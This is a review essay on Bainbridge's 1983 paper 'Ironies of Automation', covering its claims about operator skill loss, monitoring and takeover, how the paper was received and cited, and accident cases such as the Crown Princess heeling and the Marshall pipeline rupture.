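# Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation": how the 1983 paper was received and what later reviews concluded

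## What Bainbridge argued in 1983

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, published *Ironies of Automation* in 1983 in *Automatica*, a control engineering journal. In this short paper, she argued that automating an industrial process can increase the problems of its human operators instead of removing them. Operators must still step in when the automatic system fails, but long periods of automatic running take away much of what they need to do so.

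The paper belongs to human factors, the study and design of work and equipment to suit human abilities. In the United Kingdom, the field is usually called ergonomics. *What is ergonomics?*, from the European federation FEES, quotes the International Ergonomics Association's August 2000 definition, which gives the field two aims: human well-being and the performance of the whole system.

### The operator's job

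Process industries transform materials and energy, continuously or in batches, in plants such as power stations, oil refineries, steelworks, paper mills and dairies. Kluge (2014), in *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*, describes control in these plants as limiting unwanted variation in a process that changes on its own. An operator typically sets a target, such as a furnace temperature, and an automatic loop supplies the energy it requires. The operator watches the result and adjusts the target. An adjustment may take seconds or minutes to show an effect, and some plants take days to start up.

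Little of this work is visible from outside. *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task* (Bainbridge, 1974) examined how people shared out electricity among five steel-melting furnaces, under a limit on what the works could use in each half-hour. Experienced operators and students ran a computer simulation of the task while thinking aloud. The task called for only nine or ten control actions an hour, and much of the thinking went into predicting which furnace would change stage next and how that would affect total consumption. An experienced operator who saw consumption running too high might rightly do nothing because a furnace was about to finish and stop drawing power, whereas beginners reacted to the current error.

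Some engineers had hoped to do without human operators. Umbers (1976), in *A Study of Cognitive Skills in Complex Systems*, recalls that the expectation of an "unmanned plant" in the 1950s and early 1960s faded as designers met functions they could not easily automate. Designers instead adopted what the 1983 paper calls the classic approach, in which automatic equipment runs the process in normal conditions and a human operator takes responsibility for abnormal ones. The takeover is the moment when a person must assume control from the automatic system.

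The paper deals mainly with process plants and draws examples from flight decks. Both have since moved most instruments onto computer screens. A glass cockpit is a flight deck with computer displays in place of most dials, usually with a flight management system that can fly a programmed route. The displays integrate aircraft control, autopilot, communication, navigation and systems monitoring, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *No Measurable Improvement* (2010). The plant equivalent is a digital control room, where screens, software alarms and often computer-based procedures replace the fixed panels. Kluge mentions systems with 1,000 detailed displays and 20 overview displays, which operators call up on a few screens at their desks.

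### Irony, paradox and eight claims

"Ironies of Automation" begins by defining an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected", and a paradox as a "seemingly absurd though perhaps really well-founded statement". The general irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its human operator. The paradox, given later as a summary of the problem, is that automating a process gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the process could do.

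Bainbridge does not number her ironies, and she uses the word for small matters as well as large ones. Her argument comes down to eight claims, named here for convenience: designer error, leftover tasks, skill loss, missing overview, failed monitoring, checking a better decision-maker, hidden failure, and most training for the most reliable systems. The names are not hers, and she calls only some of the claims ironies. She ran no experiment for the paper. Some claims rest on other people's studies, some on reasoning alone, and some on things she had seen or heard of in plants.

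### What designers leave behind

Bainbridge argued that designers who think operators are unreliable and inefficient try to design them out of the system. But designers are human too, and their mistakes can be a major source of operating problems. Of her eight claims, this one about designer error has the weakest evidence. She admits that people who had collected figures on it were reluctant to publish them, because some kinds of error are reported more readily than others and investigators may disagree about where an error began.

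The same attitude leads the designer to automate whatever he or she can work out how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Nobody chose these leftover tasks because people do them well or because they form a sensible job, and designers may have given little thought to supporting them. Most of the paper concerns two of these tasks, monitoring the automatic system and taking over from it.

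### Skill loss

Experienced operators move a process to a new level with few actions, and the output changes smoothly. With an inexperienced operator, the output swings back and forth around the target. The difference is largely in gain (how big a change to make for a given effect) and timing. Bainbridge wrote that these refinements deteriorate most when a physical skill goes unused, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may now be an inexperienced one.

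Control engineers would say that such a person has fallen back from open-loop control, in which the operator acts on knowledge of how the process will respond, to closed-loop control, in which the operator acts, looks at the result and acts again. Umbers describes a laboratory study by Kragt and Landeweerd in which people learned to run an air-mixing apparatus. At first they overshot and undershot the target. Later they closed the valve, waited, opened it fully, waited again, and finished with one slight correction.

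An example with invented numbers shows why this matters so much when an operator takes over. A furnace is 20 degrees too cold. Each extra unit of fuel raises its temperature by 10 degrees a few minutes later, but the operator is out of practice and remembers the figure as 5. The operator adds four units, waits, and finds the furnace 20 degrees too hot. Removing four units makes it 20 degrees too cold again. The temperature keeps swinging because every correction is twice the right size.

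Now suppose that the operator correctly remembers that a normal furnace gains 5 degrees per unit of fuel, but a faulty valve is letting through twice the fuel it should. The operator adds four units and the furnace goes 20 degrees too hot, then cuts four units and it goes 20 degrees too cold. The screen shows the same trace as before. Only someone who is sure how a normal furnace behaves can tell the faulty valve from clumsy control, and the operator is no longer sure. Each correction also adds to the workload. A takeover usually means that something is already wrong, so the operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than average, but is likely to be neither.

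Operators' knowledge of the process fades, as does their manual skill. To deal with an unusual fault, they must work out new strategies from that knowledge, but people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Bainbridge illustrates this by asking readers to think of a subject in which they once passed a school exam. People also develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. Trainees who learn theory in a classroom without practical exercises have no framework for understanding it and don't get into the habit of recalling it when the task requires it.

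She therefore predicted a loss of skill, which she reported as an existing concern. Former manual operators were monitoring the first generation of automated plants, which were "riding on their skills", and later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills. If she is right, an automated plant's early record is misleadingly good, because takeovers go well while the people who learned by hand are still at work. Later accounts tend to omit this point. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) follows the paper closely in most respects but leaves the point out of its summary.

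### The missing overview

Operators base their decisions on a picture of what the process is doing and will do next. The 1983 paper calls this picture "working storage"; Bainbridge also used the plainer word "overview". It contains the results of earlier predictions and decisions, including what the operator intends to do, and very little raw data.

Bainbridge (1998) gives some evidence from air-traffic control in *Processes underlying human performance*. Bisseret questioned controllers after an hour of work and found that the experienced ones recalled an average of 33 items about the aircraft in their charge, compared with about seven items in ordinary tests of short-term memory. The controllers remembered aircraft in pairs or threes, by their relation to each other, and many of their mistakes involved placing an aircraft too far ahead. Controllers also speak of "losing the picture" all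 at once, which suggests that the picture is a single structure.

Operators need time to build a picture of the plant's state. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators who have only been monitoring and must suddenly act quickly have not had this preparation. They act on minimum information and cannot draw on a wide knowledge of the plant's state until they have had time to check and think.

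The 1998 chapter turned the figure of 15 to 30 minutes into a design recommendation, saying that systems should allow for a delay of about this long before a person can take over effectively. The evidence for the figure is thin, since the 1983 paper cites only the custom of arriving early, not a measurement, and the 1998 chapter refers back to the 1983 paper. The time needed to form an overview must also depend on the process. The 1983 paper says that an overview would be useless, even to someone who had one, when a plant fails within seconds and without warning.

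In 1998 Bainbridge thought it an open question whether a good display could give people a ready-made overview. People might be able to form one only by actively working on the task, with the display as a help.

### Watching and checking

Bainbridge argued that monitoring an automatic system for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible", even though the operator only has to see that the system is working and call a supervisor if it is not. The supervisor may also be out of practice. Bainbridge relied on research into vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare signals, which the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had begun during the Second World War after radar observers on long patrols missed submarines. From his work she concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the source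 they are watching.

That claim is stronger than what Mackworth found. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, detection accuracy in his simulated radar task fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes, then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session. His observers still detected signals, but less accurately. The results do support Bainbridge on motivation. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, reports that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, though a break or feedback on performance helped. Researchers still dispute the cause of the decline.

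Bainbridge argued that if people cannot watch the equipment, an alarm must do it. Someone then has to notice when the alarm is out of order, and an operator who has seen the equipment work acceptably for a long time will not be watching for that. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More alarms do not necessarily help either. Kluge notes that a severe failure in a nuclear power plant can change the state of 500 warning indicators in the first minute.

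Bainbridge found it "a more serious irony" that management installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. To check this, the operator has to know what correct behaviour looks like, which in a batch process may change from minute to minute. The greater difficulty is speed. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, weigh more factors and apply the criteria more exactly, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can at most judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to say whose decision should prevail when the two differ.

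This is an argument from logic, and it holds best where decisions are fast and rules are explicit. It does not rule out checking decisions slowly or checking results afterward. Bainbridge does mention one supporting study, by Ephrath, in which a system performed worse with computer aid because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

### Hidden failure, and the price of reliability

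Automatic control can also hide the fault the operator is watching for. Suppose a tank begins to leak. An automatic controller keeps the level steady by opening the inlet valve further as the leak grows. The displayed level stays normal and starts to fall only once the valve is fully open, by which time the leak may be uncontrollable. Bainbridge called this camouflage. A person controlling the level by hand might have noticed having to keep opening the valve.

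Designers of the time often worked from the "Fitts list", a comparison of what people and machines each do best. One human strength on the list was "graceful degradation", meaning that performance declines gradually rather than collapsing suddenly. Bainbridge thought computers should not imitate this, because a gradual decline is hard to spot and automatic systems "should fail obviously".

The eighth claim, which she called "perhaps the final irony", is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators. Operators who deal with alarms throughout the day get plenty of experience of thinking about the process and controlling it, but they get none in a plant that almost never needs them to step in. Training has limits, since no simulator can present a fault that nobody has foreseen. Written procedures cannot cover every case either, and she found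 it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the system for their intelligence.

### Boring but responsible

In a section on operators' attitudes, Bainbridge described a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She suggested that skill is valuable to operators partly because it lets them know they can take over if they have to. Without that skill, she argued, the job is one of the worst types, because it is very boring and carries great responsibility but gives operators no opportunity to acquire or keep the qualities that the responsibility demands.

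Bainbridge argued that skill also brings workers status, both inside and outside the workplace. Workers whose jobs have been reduced to monitoring may insist on high pay as the last sign of a status the work no longer justifies, which creates odd pay differences between jobs. Strauch's summary of the paper mentions boredom but not pay. On health and morale, Bainbridge cited a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues, which associated controllable processes and coherent information with low stress and good health, and fast processes with high stress and poor health. These findings were correlations, and she said she was greatly simplifying them.

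### Remedies

Most of her remedies depend on the process. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the equipment should do it automatically. Where a failure takes only seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, she proposed alarms supported by some analysis, automatic systems that watch for unusual movements in the process, and a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice if managers would not take that idea seriously. If operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient.

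Bainbridge was not arguing against automation, and she wanted more of it for the fastest failures. The paper's third section, nearly as long as its account of the ironies, discusses how computers can help a person who stays in control. They can give advice, catch errors, improve displays or take over part of the load. The findings she reviewed were mixed. In one set of experiments, people did better by hand when they had a single loop to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator, which suggested to her that such help is best kept for busy periods. Another study showed that people must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or the same confusion arises as in a human team with no clear division of responsibility. She expected people to remain in automated systems anyway, partly because some products are not worth the cost of full automation and partly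 because the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human in them. She concluded that automating does not necessarily remove the difficulties, and that resolving them may take "even greater technological ingenuity than does classic automation".

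## How the paper became a standard reference

Bainbridge first presented "Ironies of Automation" in September 1982 in Baden-Baden, West Germany, at an international conference on man-machine systems. The International Federation of Automatic Control, one of the organisers, holds the copyright in the version published in the journal *Automatica*. According to a note on the first page, the journal received the paper on 16 December 1982 and a revised version on 23 May 1983. The journal published it later that year as a "Brief Paper" of five pages, including references.

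On the website where she has collected her work, Bainbridge calls the paper "that lowest of the low - an uninvited conference presentation". She says that most of the other papers there were invited and that none of them went through peer review. This one did get some scrutiny. According to the note on its first page, an editor, A. Sage, recommended the revised version for publication, but the note doesn't mention referees.

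In 1987 Rasmussen, Duncan and Leplat reprinted the paper as a chapter in *New technology and human error*, where it reached a different set of readers. Some authors now cite the chapter instead of the journal version. Hollnagel and Dekker do so in *The ironies of human factors* (2025) and describe the chapter as highly cited. Bainbridge knows of several other reprints and of German and Spanish translations, but she doesn't own the copyright and hasn't kept track of them.

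James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, discussed the argument under Bainbridge's title in his widely used textbook, *Human Error* (1990). He began with her two points about designers and added that operators remain in automated plants because designers cannot foresee every failure. The argument fit his own thesis. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), he traced several recent disasters to mistakes that people had made long before the emergency began. A clear example of such a mistake is a design error that goes unnoticed in an automatic system until conditions expose it.

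Strauch sees Bainbridge's influence in most of the topics that automation researchers took up in the following decades. These include excessive trust in automatic advice, the loss of manual skill, and the poor performance of people who are out of the loop, meaning that they no longer take part in control and so are slower to notice, understand and correct a failure. He does not try to work out how much of this research drew on her paper and how much would have been done anyway.

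### Why readers were receptive

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered a partial meltdown. Automatic equipment had started the emergency cooling water, but the operators misread the reactor's state from their instruments and cut the water back. According to Strauch, the finding of operator error in a system that most people had thought safe led managers, designers and regulators to call for removing operators altogether. He does not name anyone who called for this, and Bainbridge does not mention the accident in her 1983 paper. But she opens the paper by criticizing designers who consider operators unreliable and want them out of the system, the attitude Strauch describes.

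The accident also gave readers an example of too many alarms. According to the writer Robert Cringely, whose account theodp relays in the Slashdot post *Three Mile Island Memories*, the plant's computer found about 700 things wrong in the first few minutes, and the one audible alarm rang continuously until someone shut it off as useless. The number may not be exact, since the post is a second-hand version of a memory from thirty years earlier.

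Until then, many researchers had treated the operator as a system component whose performance they could predict. Strauch quotes a 1967 article by Suggs, who reported growing acceptance of the idea that a person works as a servomechanism, a device that automatically corrects its own errors. He also describes how Siegel and Wolf modelled a fighter pilot landing on an aircraft carrier and launching a missile. They assumed that the pilot would remember the right steps and carry them out in the right order. Such models could not easily account for an operator whose abilities changed because a machine had taken over the work. Bainbridge had already criticised engineering models of the operator in a 1981 book chapter.

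Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry had already made much of Bainbridge's case for aviation. Their "Flight-Deck Automation: Promises and Problems", published in *Ergonomics* in 1980, discussed a series of accidents in which they argued that automating a pilot's task had played a part. They rejected the assumption that automation eliminates human error. Strauch finds that their article raised the same concerns about lost skills, long periods of monitoring and morale that Bainbridge raised three years later. They also covered practical matters such as false alarms and crews entering the wrong data. Bainbridge cited them three times, once on the importance of feedback. She wrote that people controlling a process by hand often see the results of their actions soon enough to correct their own errors, but that Wiener and Curry gave examples of people making the same types of error when they set up and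 monitored automatic equipment without adequate feedback.

Wiener continued to make this point, arguing in *Reflections on Human Error* (1989) that automation changes people's role and the kinds of error they make, and may lead to "fewer, but more critical errors". Readers who had not read Bainbridge could have learned much of her argument from him.

### Why her paper overtook the others

In early November 2016, Strauch searched Google Scholar and found 1,800 works that cited "Ironies of Automation". He found 564 that cited Wiener and Curry's article and 488 that cited a well-known 1990 paper by the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, which blamed poor feedback for many of automation's problems.

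Strauch suggests several reasons why Bainbridge overtook Wiener and Curry. They wrote only about aviation, while she wrote about industrial systems in general. Readers may have been more willing to hear about the drawbacks of automation in 1983 than in 1980. She made her points briefly and in a form that a wider audience could understand. The ironies may also be so basic to automation that researchers and practitioners easily saw their relevance. Strauch thinks a combination of these reasons is most likely, but he cannot test any of them.

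Timing looks like the weakest of these reasons, since Wiener and Curry also published after Three Mile Island. Breadth is a better explanation, because the paper later caught on in fields unrelated to cockpits. The title probably helped too, since later authors have found it easy to adapt. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues adapted it for *The ironies of automation ... still going strong at 30?* (2012), a review of how the ironies fared in newer technologies.

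A paper's citation total varies between databases and is usually highest in Google Scholar, which collects scholarly writing from across the web, including theses and reports. Scopus indexes a selected set of journals, books and conference proceedings, and Crossref counts the references that publishers have registered with it. Strauch's comparison is fair because he took all three figures from the same database at about the same time. A database may also count citations of the 1987 reprint, a book chapter, separately from those of the original paper.

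Strauch also noticed ten new citing works in the two weeks before his count. At that rate, about 260 a year, the total would reach roughly 4,400 by the end of 2026. The true figure could be well above or below this, because two weeks is a very short period to project from.

### The dispute over Rasmussen's influence

Strauch's article is a tribute, and Bainbridge has thanked him for gathering the evidence of her paper's influence. But she was "horrified" to read that she had worked within the ideas of Jens Rasmussen, the Danish engineer who co-edited the 1987 reprint.

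Rasmussen distinguished three levels of behaviour. At the skill-based level, people act smoothly from long practice, with little conscious thought. At the rule-based level, they recognise a familiar situation and apply a known procedure. At the knowledge-based level, no procedure fits, so they have to reason from an understanding of how the system works. According to Strauch, Rasmussen explained operators' errors by the complexity of their tasks and by their skill and experience, and Bainbridge extended this work to automated systems.

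Bainbridge gives a different account. She learned her methods between 1962 and 1964 in Ted Crossman's research group at Oxford, which studied process operators at work, and says that Rasmussen began publishing on the subject only later in the 1960s. Her ideas about how operators think came from her doctoral research, completed in 1972. At the time she was a junior member of staff at a minor university and did not receive reports from foreign laboratories. Later in her career she was known for criticising Rasmussen's models, though she admits she was often too polite to name him in print.

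Bainbridge objects to Rasmussen's models because of the kind of work he had studied. He had observed maintenance technicians tracing faults in equipment that did not change while they thought, whereas a process operator has to keep up with a plant that is changing all the time. She says the models therefore leave out three things such an operator does: building up an overview of the situation, actively looking for the information his or her thinking requires, and anticipating what will happen next.

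Strauch has some evidence for his view, since Bainbridge and Rasmussen moved in the same circles. In August 1980, NATO and Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, where Rasmussen worked, sponsored a symposium on how people detect and diagnose failures. Rasmussen and Rouse (1981) published the papers, including one by Bainbridge, in *Human Detection and Diagnosis of System Failures*. Her 1983 reference list includes seven chapters from that volume, her own among them, and two other works by Rasmussen. A reader could reasonably conclude from the references alone that she belonged to Rasmussen's school.

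The 1983 paper suggests the opposite. Strauch relies on Bainbridge's statement that the change from knowledge-based thinking to "reflex" reaction is not only a matter of practice. The terms are Rasmussen's, but in context Bainbridge is expressing a reservation about using his levels of behaviour to design displays. Goodstein had discussed displays to suit each level. Bainbridge replied that the same person may do the same task in different ways at different times, depending on how uncertain the situation is, so a display based only on the operator's overall level of skill might confuse rather than help.

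Strauch then connects this sentence with a phrase from the previous page, "reliable automatic response is necessary", and takes it to mean that operators need enough experience to respond automatically. He misreads the phrase, which comes from Bainbridge's discussion of plants that can fail within a few seconds, where she wanted the equipment to respond because no operator could do so in time. Strauch also places Bainbridge in the tradition of the sociologist Charles Perrow as well as Rasmussen, but the Perrow book he cites, *Normal Accidents*, came out a year after her paper.

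Bainbridge has the better case on the origin of her ideas. She cited her own 1975 work for "working storage", her term for the overview, and used Rasmussen's levels only when discussing displays.

The dispute also affects how to remedy bad takeovers. More practice is the obvious remedy if the paper is mainly about operators' errors and levels of skill, but it will not be enough if the paper is mainly about the overview. For example, two equally skilled operators might both be fresh from a week in the simulator, but one has spent the morning running a plant by hand while the other has watched an automatic system run it. If a pump fails, the first already knows which tank was nearly full and what he or she was about to do next, while the second has to find this out as the level rises. Simulator practice may make that search quicker, but it cannot replace what the second operator would have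 learned by running the plant that morning. That operator needs either more time or a part in the work before anything goes wrong.

This point is easy to miss, as Strauch's own summary of the paper shows. He quotes Bainbridge's remark that an operator who has to act quickly can do so only on minimum information, but he attributes this to the operator not knowing enough about the automation's logic. Bainbridge meant information about the state of the plant at that moment, which even an expert on its logic would have to look up.

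Neither reading covers the whole paper. Bainbridge fairly calls the overview one of the paper's key issues, but she gives at least as much space to fading skills and the difficulty of monitoring.

### Beyond human factors

Computer scientists had taken up the argument by 2002, when David Patterson showed a slide headed "The Automation Irony" at a conference on data storage. The slide, which USENIX's *ACME* preserves, lists several of Bainbridge's points without naming her: automation turns some operator errors into design errors, which are harder to detect, and leaves people with complex, unfamiliar tasks and no hands-on experience of control.

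By 2012, Bainbridge's name was familiar in web operations, the work of keeping large websites running. John Allspaw's *A Mature Role for Automation* (2012) called the paper "modern canonical" and recommended it to any self-respecting engineer. Allspaw was writing for colleagues who wanted to automate everything, and he made clear that he favoured automation himself. He also warned that web operations differ from aviation, where far more research has gone into the controls and displays. One of his correspondents, Adam Jacob, thought the practical use of the ironies was to make engineers ask when it is safe to automate a task and how to make it safe.

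The paper was also easy to get hold of. In May 2014 someone posted a link on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, to the copy on Bainbridge's earlier website. By 2016 the paper was in the bibliography that O'Reilly published with *Site Reliability Engineering*, a book by Google staff about running the company's services.

The book lists Bainbridge's paper in its bibliography but does not generally share its view. In the chapter on automation, Google's engineers say that automation is better than manual operation in most circumstances, and that a system that needs neither is better still. They describe an advertising database whose main copy had to move between machines. Moving it by hand took 30 to 90 minutes, but their reliability targets required a move in less than 30 seconds. In 2009 they finished a program that met this limit 95 percent of the time. Bainbridge would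 have had little reason to object to automating a response that had to be so fast.

Other parts of the chapter are closer to Bainbridge's worries. In one incident, engineers had set up a large storage cluster to leave the first disk in each machine unused. A year later, an automatic program treated the unused disk as a sign that the machines held no data, and wiped them all. Google had other copies, so nothing was lost, but the incident is a good example of what she meant by designer error. The engineers also say that crucial automation that runs only every few months tends to be fragile, because its faults take so long to appear. Bainbridge had made a similar point about people who rarely practise a skill.

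Meg Leta Jones adapted Bainbridge's title for "The Ironies of Automation Law", a 2015 policy article in a Vanderbilt University law journal. Strauch treats the article as a sign of how far the influence of Bainbridge's paper had spread.

The press had picked up the argument earlier, mostly in connection with air accidents. IEEE Spectrum's *Are We Automating Ourselves Into a Corner*, a follow-up to a story called "Automated to Death", credits the argument to a 1975 paper by Bibby and colleagues and says Bainbridge expanded on it. This is partly right. Her introduction quotes their "paradoxical conclusion" that highly automated systems still depend on people, but the quoted passage doesn't mention fading skills, hidden failures or the difficulty of monitoring. In *On Resilience in Automated Systems Failures and Human Factor* (July 2012), the programmer Mathias Meyer followed the magazine's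 articles back to her paper and asked readers to build software with the limits of human monitors in mind. Allspaw recommended a post by Meyer two months later.

Bainbridge has watched the paper's spread with interest and some amusement. A nephew told her that people working on self-driving vehicles often quote it, and his wife came across it in her work on protein structures. Bainbridge has also seen it mentioned in the same sentence as toddler gates. She is less happy about how the rest of her work has been received. She writes that the ironies are taken seriously, but she wonders whether researchers still think of complex mental work as a straight line from input to response. She had spent years arguing that it goes in cycles and depends on context.

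### What summaries keep and drop

Bainbridge did not number her ironies, and later writers have numbered them differently. Hollnagel and Dekker's "first irony" concerns what happens as control systems become more advanced, while Allspaw's is that designers make errors too. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020), a summary for general readers, has its own numbered list. A reference to "Bainbridge's second irony" is therefore unclear unless the writer says which irony is meant.

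Allspaw's summary covers five of Bainbridge's eight claims. He took the claims about designer error and the tasks left over for operators from the paper itself. He took the other three, about failed monitoring, skill loss and the most reliable systems needing the most training, from a paraphrase in a later book by Reason. He left out operators' lack of an overview, the difficulty of checking a computer that makes better decisions than they do, and the way automatic control can hide a failure. Strauch explains the difficulty of checking such a computer, but his summary also omits hidden failures, as well as the irony about training.

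Short summaries of the paper can change its meaning. *Beware The Automation Paradox*, a blog post from the consultancy Forrester, reduces it to one sentence, in which Bainbridge says that removing the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts more difficult. The post then takes this to mean that only the hard parts are left for people. Bainbridge made the stronger claim that the hard parts themselves become harder once the easy ones are gone. The post also places her at the University of Reading, where she had worked in the 1970s, instead of University College London.

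The most serious common omission is the overview, because without it the paper seems to recommend little more than regular practice. Some summaries include it, such as Andrew Clark's short online one, which mentions that an operator taking over may not know what state the system is in. Skill loss is probably easier to pass on because most people have lost a skill through disuse, whereas "working storage" sounds like part of a computer and takes a paragraph to explain.

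Summaries also tend to pass over the paper's third section, on computer help for operators, which can make Bainbridge seem more hostile to automation than she was. Strauch treats the section mainly as a call for further research.

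## The view that the ironies remain unresolved

Two reviews make the main case that Bainbridge's ironies remain unresolved, but they give different reasons. In 2012, Baxter and colleagues asked how well society had dealt with the ironies over three decades. Strauch, whose article appeared online in 2017 and in print in 2018, looked for them in accidents, including several he had helped to investigate.

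### Faster and more reliable machines

Baxter and colleagues revisited the original ironies and looked for them in case studies of aviation, financial trading and cloud computing, in which companies rent computing power instead of running their own machines. They found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. They concluded that the harder people push technology, the more they need skilled, well-practised staff as a last line of defence.

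They also reported a new irony from cloud computing, where cheaper resources can lead to less dependable systems if developers bypass their company's procedures. For example, a developer who once had to ask the IT department for a server, and so got one with backups and security checks, can now rent one in minutes without telling anybody. This is an irony in Bainbridge's sense, because cheap spare capacity ought to make systems more dependable. It has little to do with operators, though, and is closest to her claim about designer error, except that developers can now avoid the colleagues who might have caught their mistakes.

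A year later, Baxter and Cartlidge's *Flying by the seat of their pants* (2013) applied the ironies to high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. The fastest trades then took about 10 microseconds, while a person needs 150 to 200 milliseconds to respond to a simple light or sound. A system could therefore make at least 15,000 trades before the person watching it reacted. This is an extreme form of the problem of checking a better decision-maker, because the trader can follow only a coarse, delayed summary of what the system is doing.

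On 1 August 2012 the US firm Knight Capital began trading with new software and lost $440 million in the 45 minutes it took to stop it. Baxter and Cartlidge thought the exact cause was uncertain, but the most convincing explanation to them was that Knight had accidentally released its test software onto the live exchange, where it kept buying at the higher of two prices and selling at the lower. The test software did not show profit or loss, so the traders did not know anything was wrong. If this is what happened, it is a good example of hidden failure and of why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

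Baxter and Cartlidge are less pessimistic than Strauch. They wrote that the ironies in trading "can be overcome", by means that depend on the size, complexity and speed of the system. They give the example of the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when a leading US share index fell by about 600 points in five minutes. Prices steadied only after an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. Bainbridge had recommended automatic responses for failures this fast. Baxter and Cartlidge think the ironies persist because organisations still don't give operators the resources to do their job, a failure that can be corrected.

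### The Crown Princess

Strauch had retired from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, by the time his article came out. He had worked on the agency's investigations of three of the cases below, which involved a cruise ship, a pipeline and a Boeing 747. He had also worked on its support for Colombia's investigation of a fourth, the crash near Cali.

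The cruise ship Crown Princess had been in service for about a month when it left Port Canaveral, Florida, on 18 July 2006 with 4,545 people on board. (Strauch's figure of 4,454 looks like a slip.) At 15:01 the crew switched the steering to the trackpilot, the autopilot in the ship's integrated navigation system. Two minutes later the captain noticed the heading wandering. The NTSB's *Heeling Accident on M/V Crown Princess* (2008) attributes this partly to the ship travelling fast with only about 26 feet of water under its keel, which makes steering unpredictable. The trackpilot setting that controls how far the heading may stray before the rudders correct it made the wandering worse, because it was at a level meant for bad weather although the sea was calm.

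An alarm sounded because the rudders had turned as far as the trackpilot was allowed to move them. The staff captain, who was second in command, raised the limit from 5 degrees to 10, which allowed the ship to swing further. At 15:18 the captain gave control to the second officer, and four minutes later the captain and staff captain left the bridge while the heading was still unsteady.

At 15:24 the second officer saw a red indicator showing a fast turn to port. He switched off the trackpilot and took the wheel, meaning to turn to starboard, but turned it 10 degrees to port. Over the next minute he swung the wheel back and forth by as much as 45 degrees. The rudders moved at only about 3 degrees a second and could not keep up. A fourth officer warned him that he was at port ten after he had already turned the wheel the other way. The ship leaned 24 degrees, water and swimmers spilled out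 of the pools, and 298 people were injured, 14 of them seriously.

Strauch links the accident to what Bainbridge wrote about skill loss. Bainbridge predicted that a person taking over might make the process oscillate, and might then be unable to tell a system fault from their own clumsy control. Strauch thinks the accident followed this prediction "almost precisely", and his judgment is fair for the minute at the wheel.

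Her explanation for the swinging, that skills fade during long periods of monitoring, fits less well. The NTSB thought the second officer lacked emergency ship-handling skills, but found no deficiency in his training or background to explain his steering. He had come from a short posting on a ship that mostly used manual steering. He had never switched from automatic to manual steering himself, according to Professional Mariner's *Sharp heeling of cruise ship caused by steering mistake, NTSB says*. He may never have learned the skill. On the bridge recording, a helmsman turns the wheel while the captain gives the orders, so an officer could go without practice at the wheel even on a ship with no autopilot.

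Strauch also writes that the second officer lacked an overview, knowing nothing of the settings and believing that the ship was properly established on its course. But the second officer had been on the bridge the whole time, and he identifies the rudder-limit alarm in the NTSB's transcript. He told investigators that he had noticed the excessive turning and offered to return to hand steering, though they could not confirm this from the recording. He seems to have known that something was wrong but not why, and the captain was no better informed.

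### The Marshall pipeline

On 25 July 2010 an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge burst near Marshall, Michigan, during the last minute of a planned shutdown. According to the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), three alarms appeared almost at once on the operator's screen in the company's control centre in Edmonton, Alberta. Within five minutes the leak-detection system also raised an alarm reserved for the largest leaks.

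An analyst attributed the leak alarm to column separation, in which a bubble of vapour forms in the line. The alarm then cleared by itself, because it worked by detecting a mismatch in the volume of oil and there was no mismatch once the flow stopped. A new shift took over that evening, and its operator later said that nobody had told him about the alarms. The company did not require written handover notes.

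At 4:04 the next morning the staff restarted the line and pumped for about an hour. At 7:20 they tried again for half an hour. More leak alarms sounded, and the staff again blamed column separation. Those two attempts accounted for 81 percent of the roughly 843,000 gallons that escaped. A supervisor had just given permission for a third attempt when a gas utility worker called to report oil on the ground, more than 17 hours after the rupture. Strauch wrongly describes the caller as a company employee.

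Strauch uses this, his main example of failed monitoring, to show the limits of the obvious remedy, an alarm. He also cites a 1987 US train crash that killed 16 people after someone had silenced an alarm, and the 2009 crash of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, which killed everyone on board. The Air France pilots faced so many speed and stall warnings at once that they could not work out the cause, which was ice in the tubes that measure airspeed, and the aircraft crashed into the Atlantic. At Marshall the operators also called in supervisors, who accepted the wrong diagnosis. Bainbridge had warned that a supervisor might be as out of practice as the operator.

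In the Marshall case, however, the staff noticed the alarms and explained them away, so fading attention was not the problem. They had some reason to do so. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* reports that the same line had had three column separations in the previous 12 months. It also quotes Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety expert, who said that 99 of every 100 leak alarms are false. But the land around Marshall is fairly flat, and column separation usually occurs where a line changes height.

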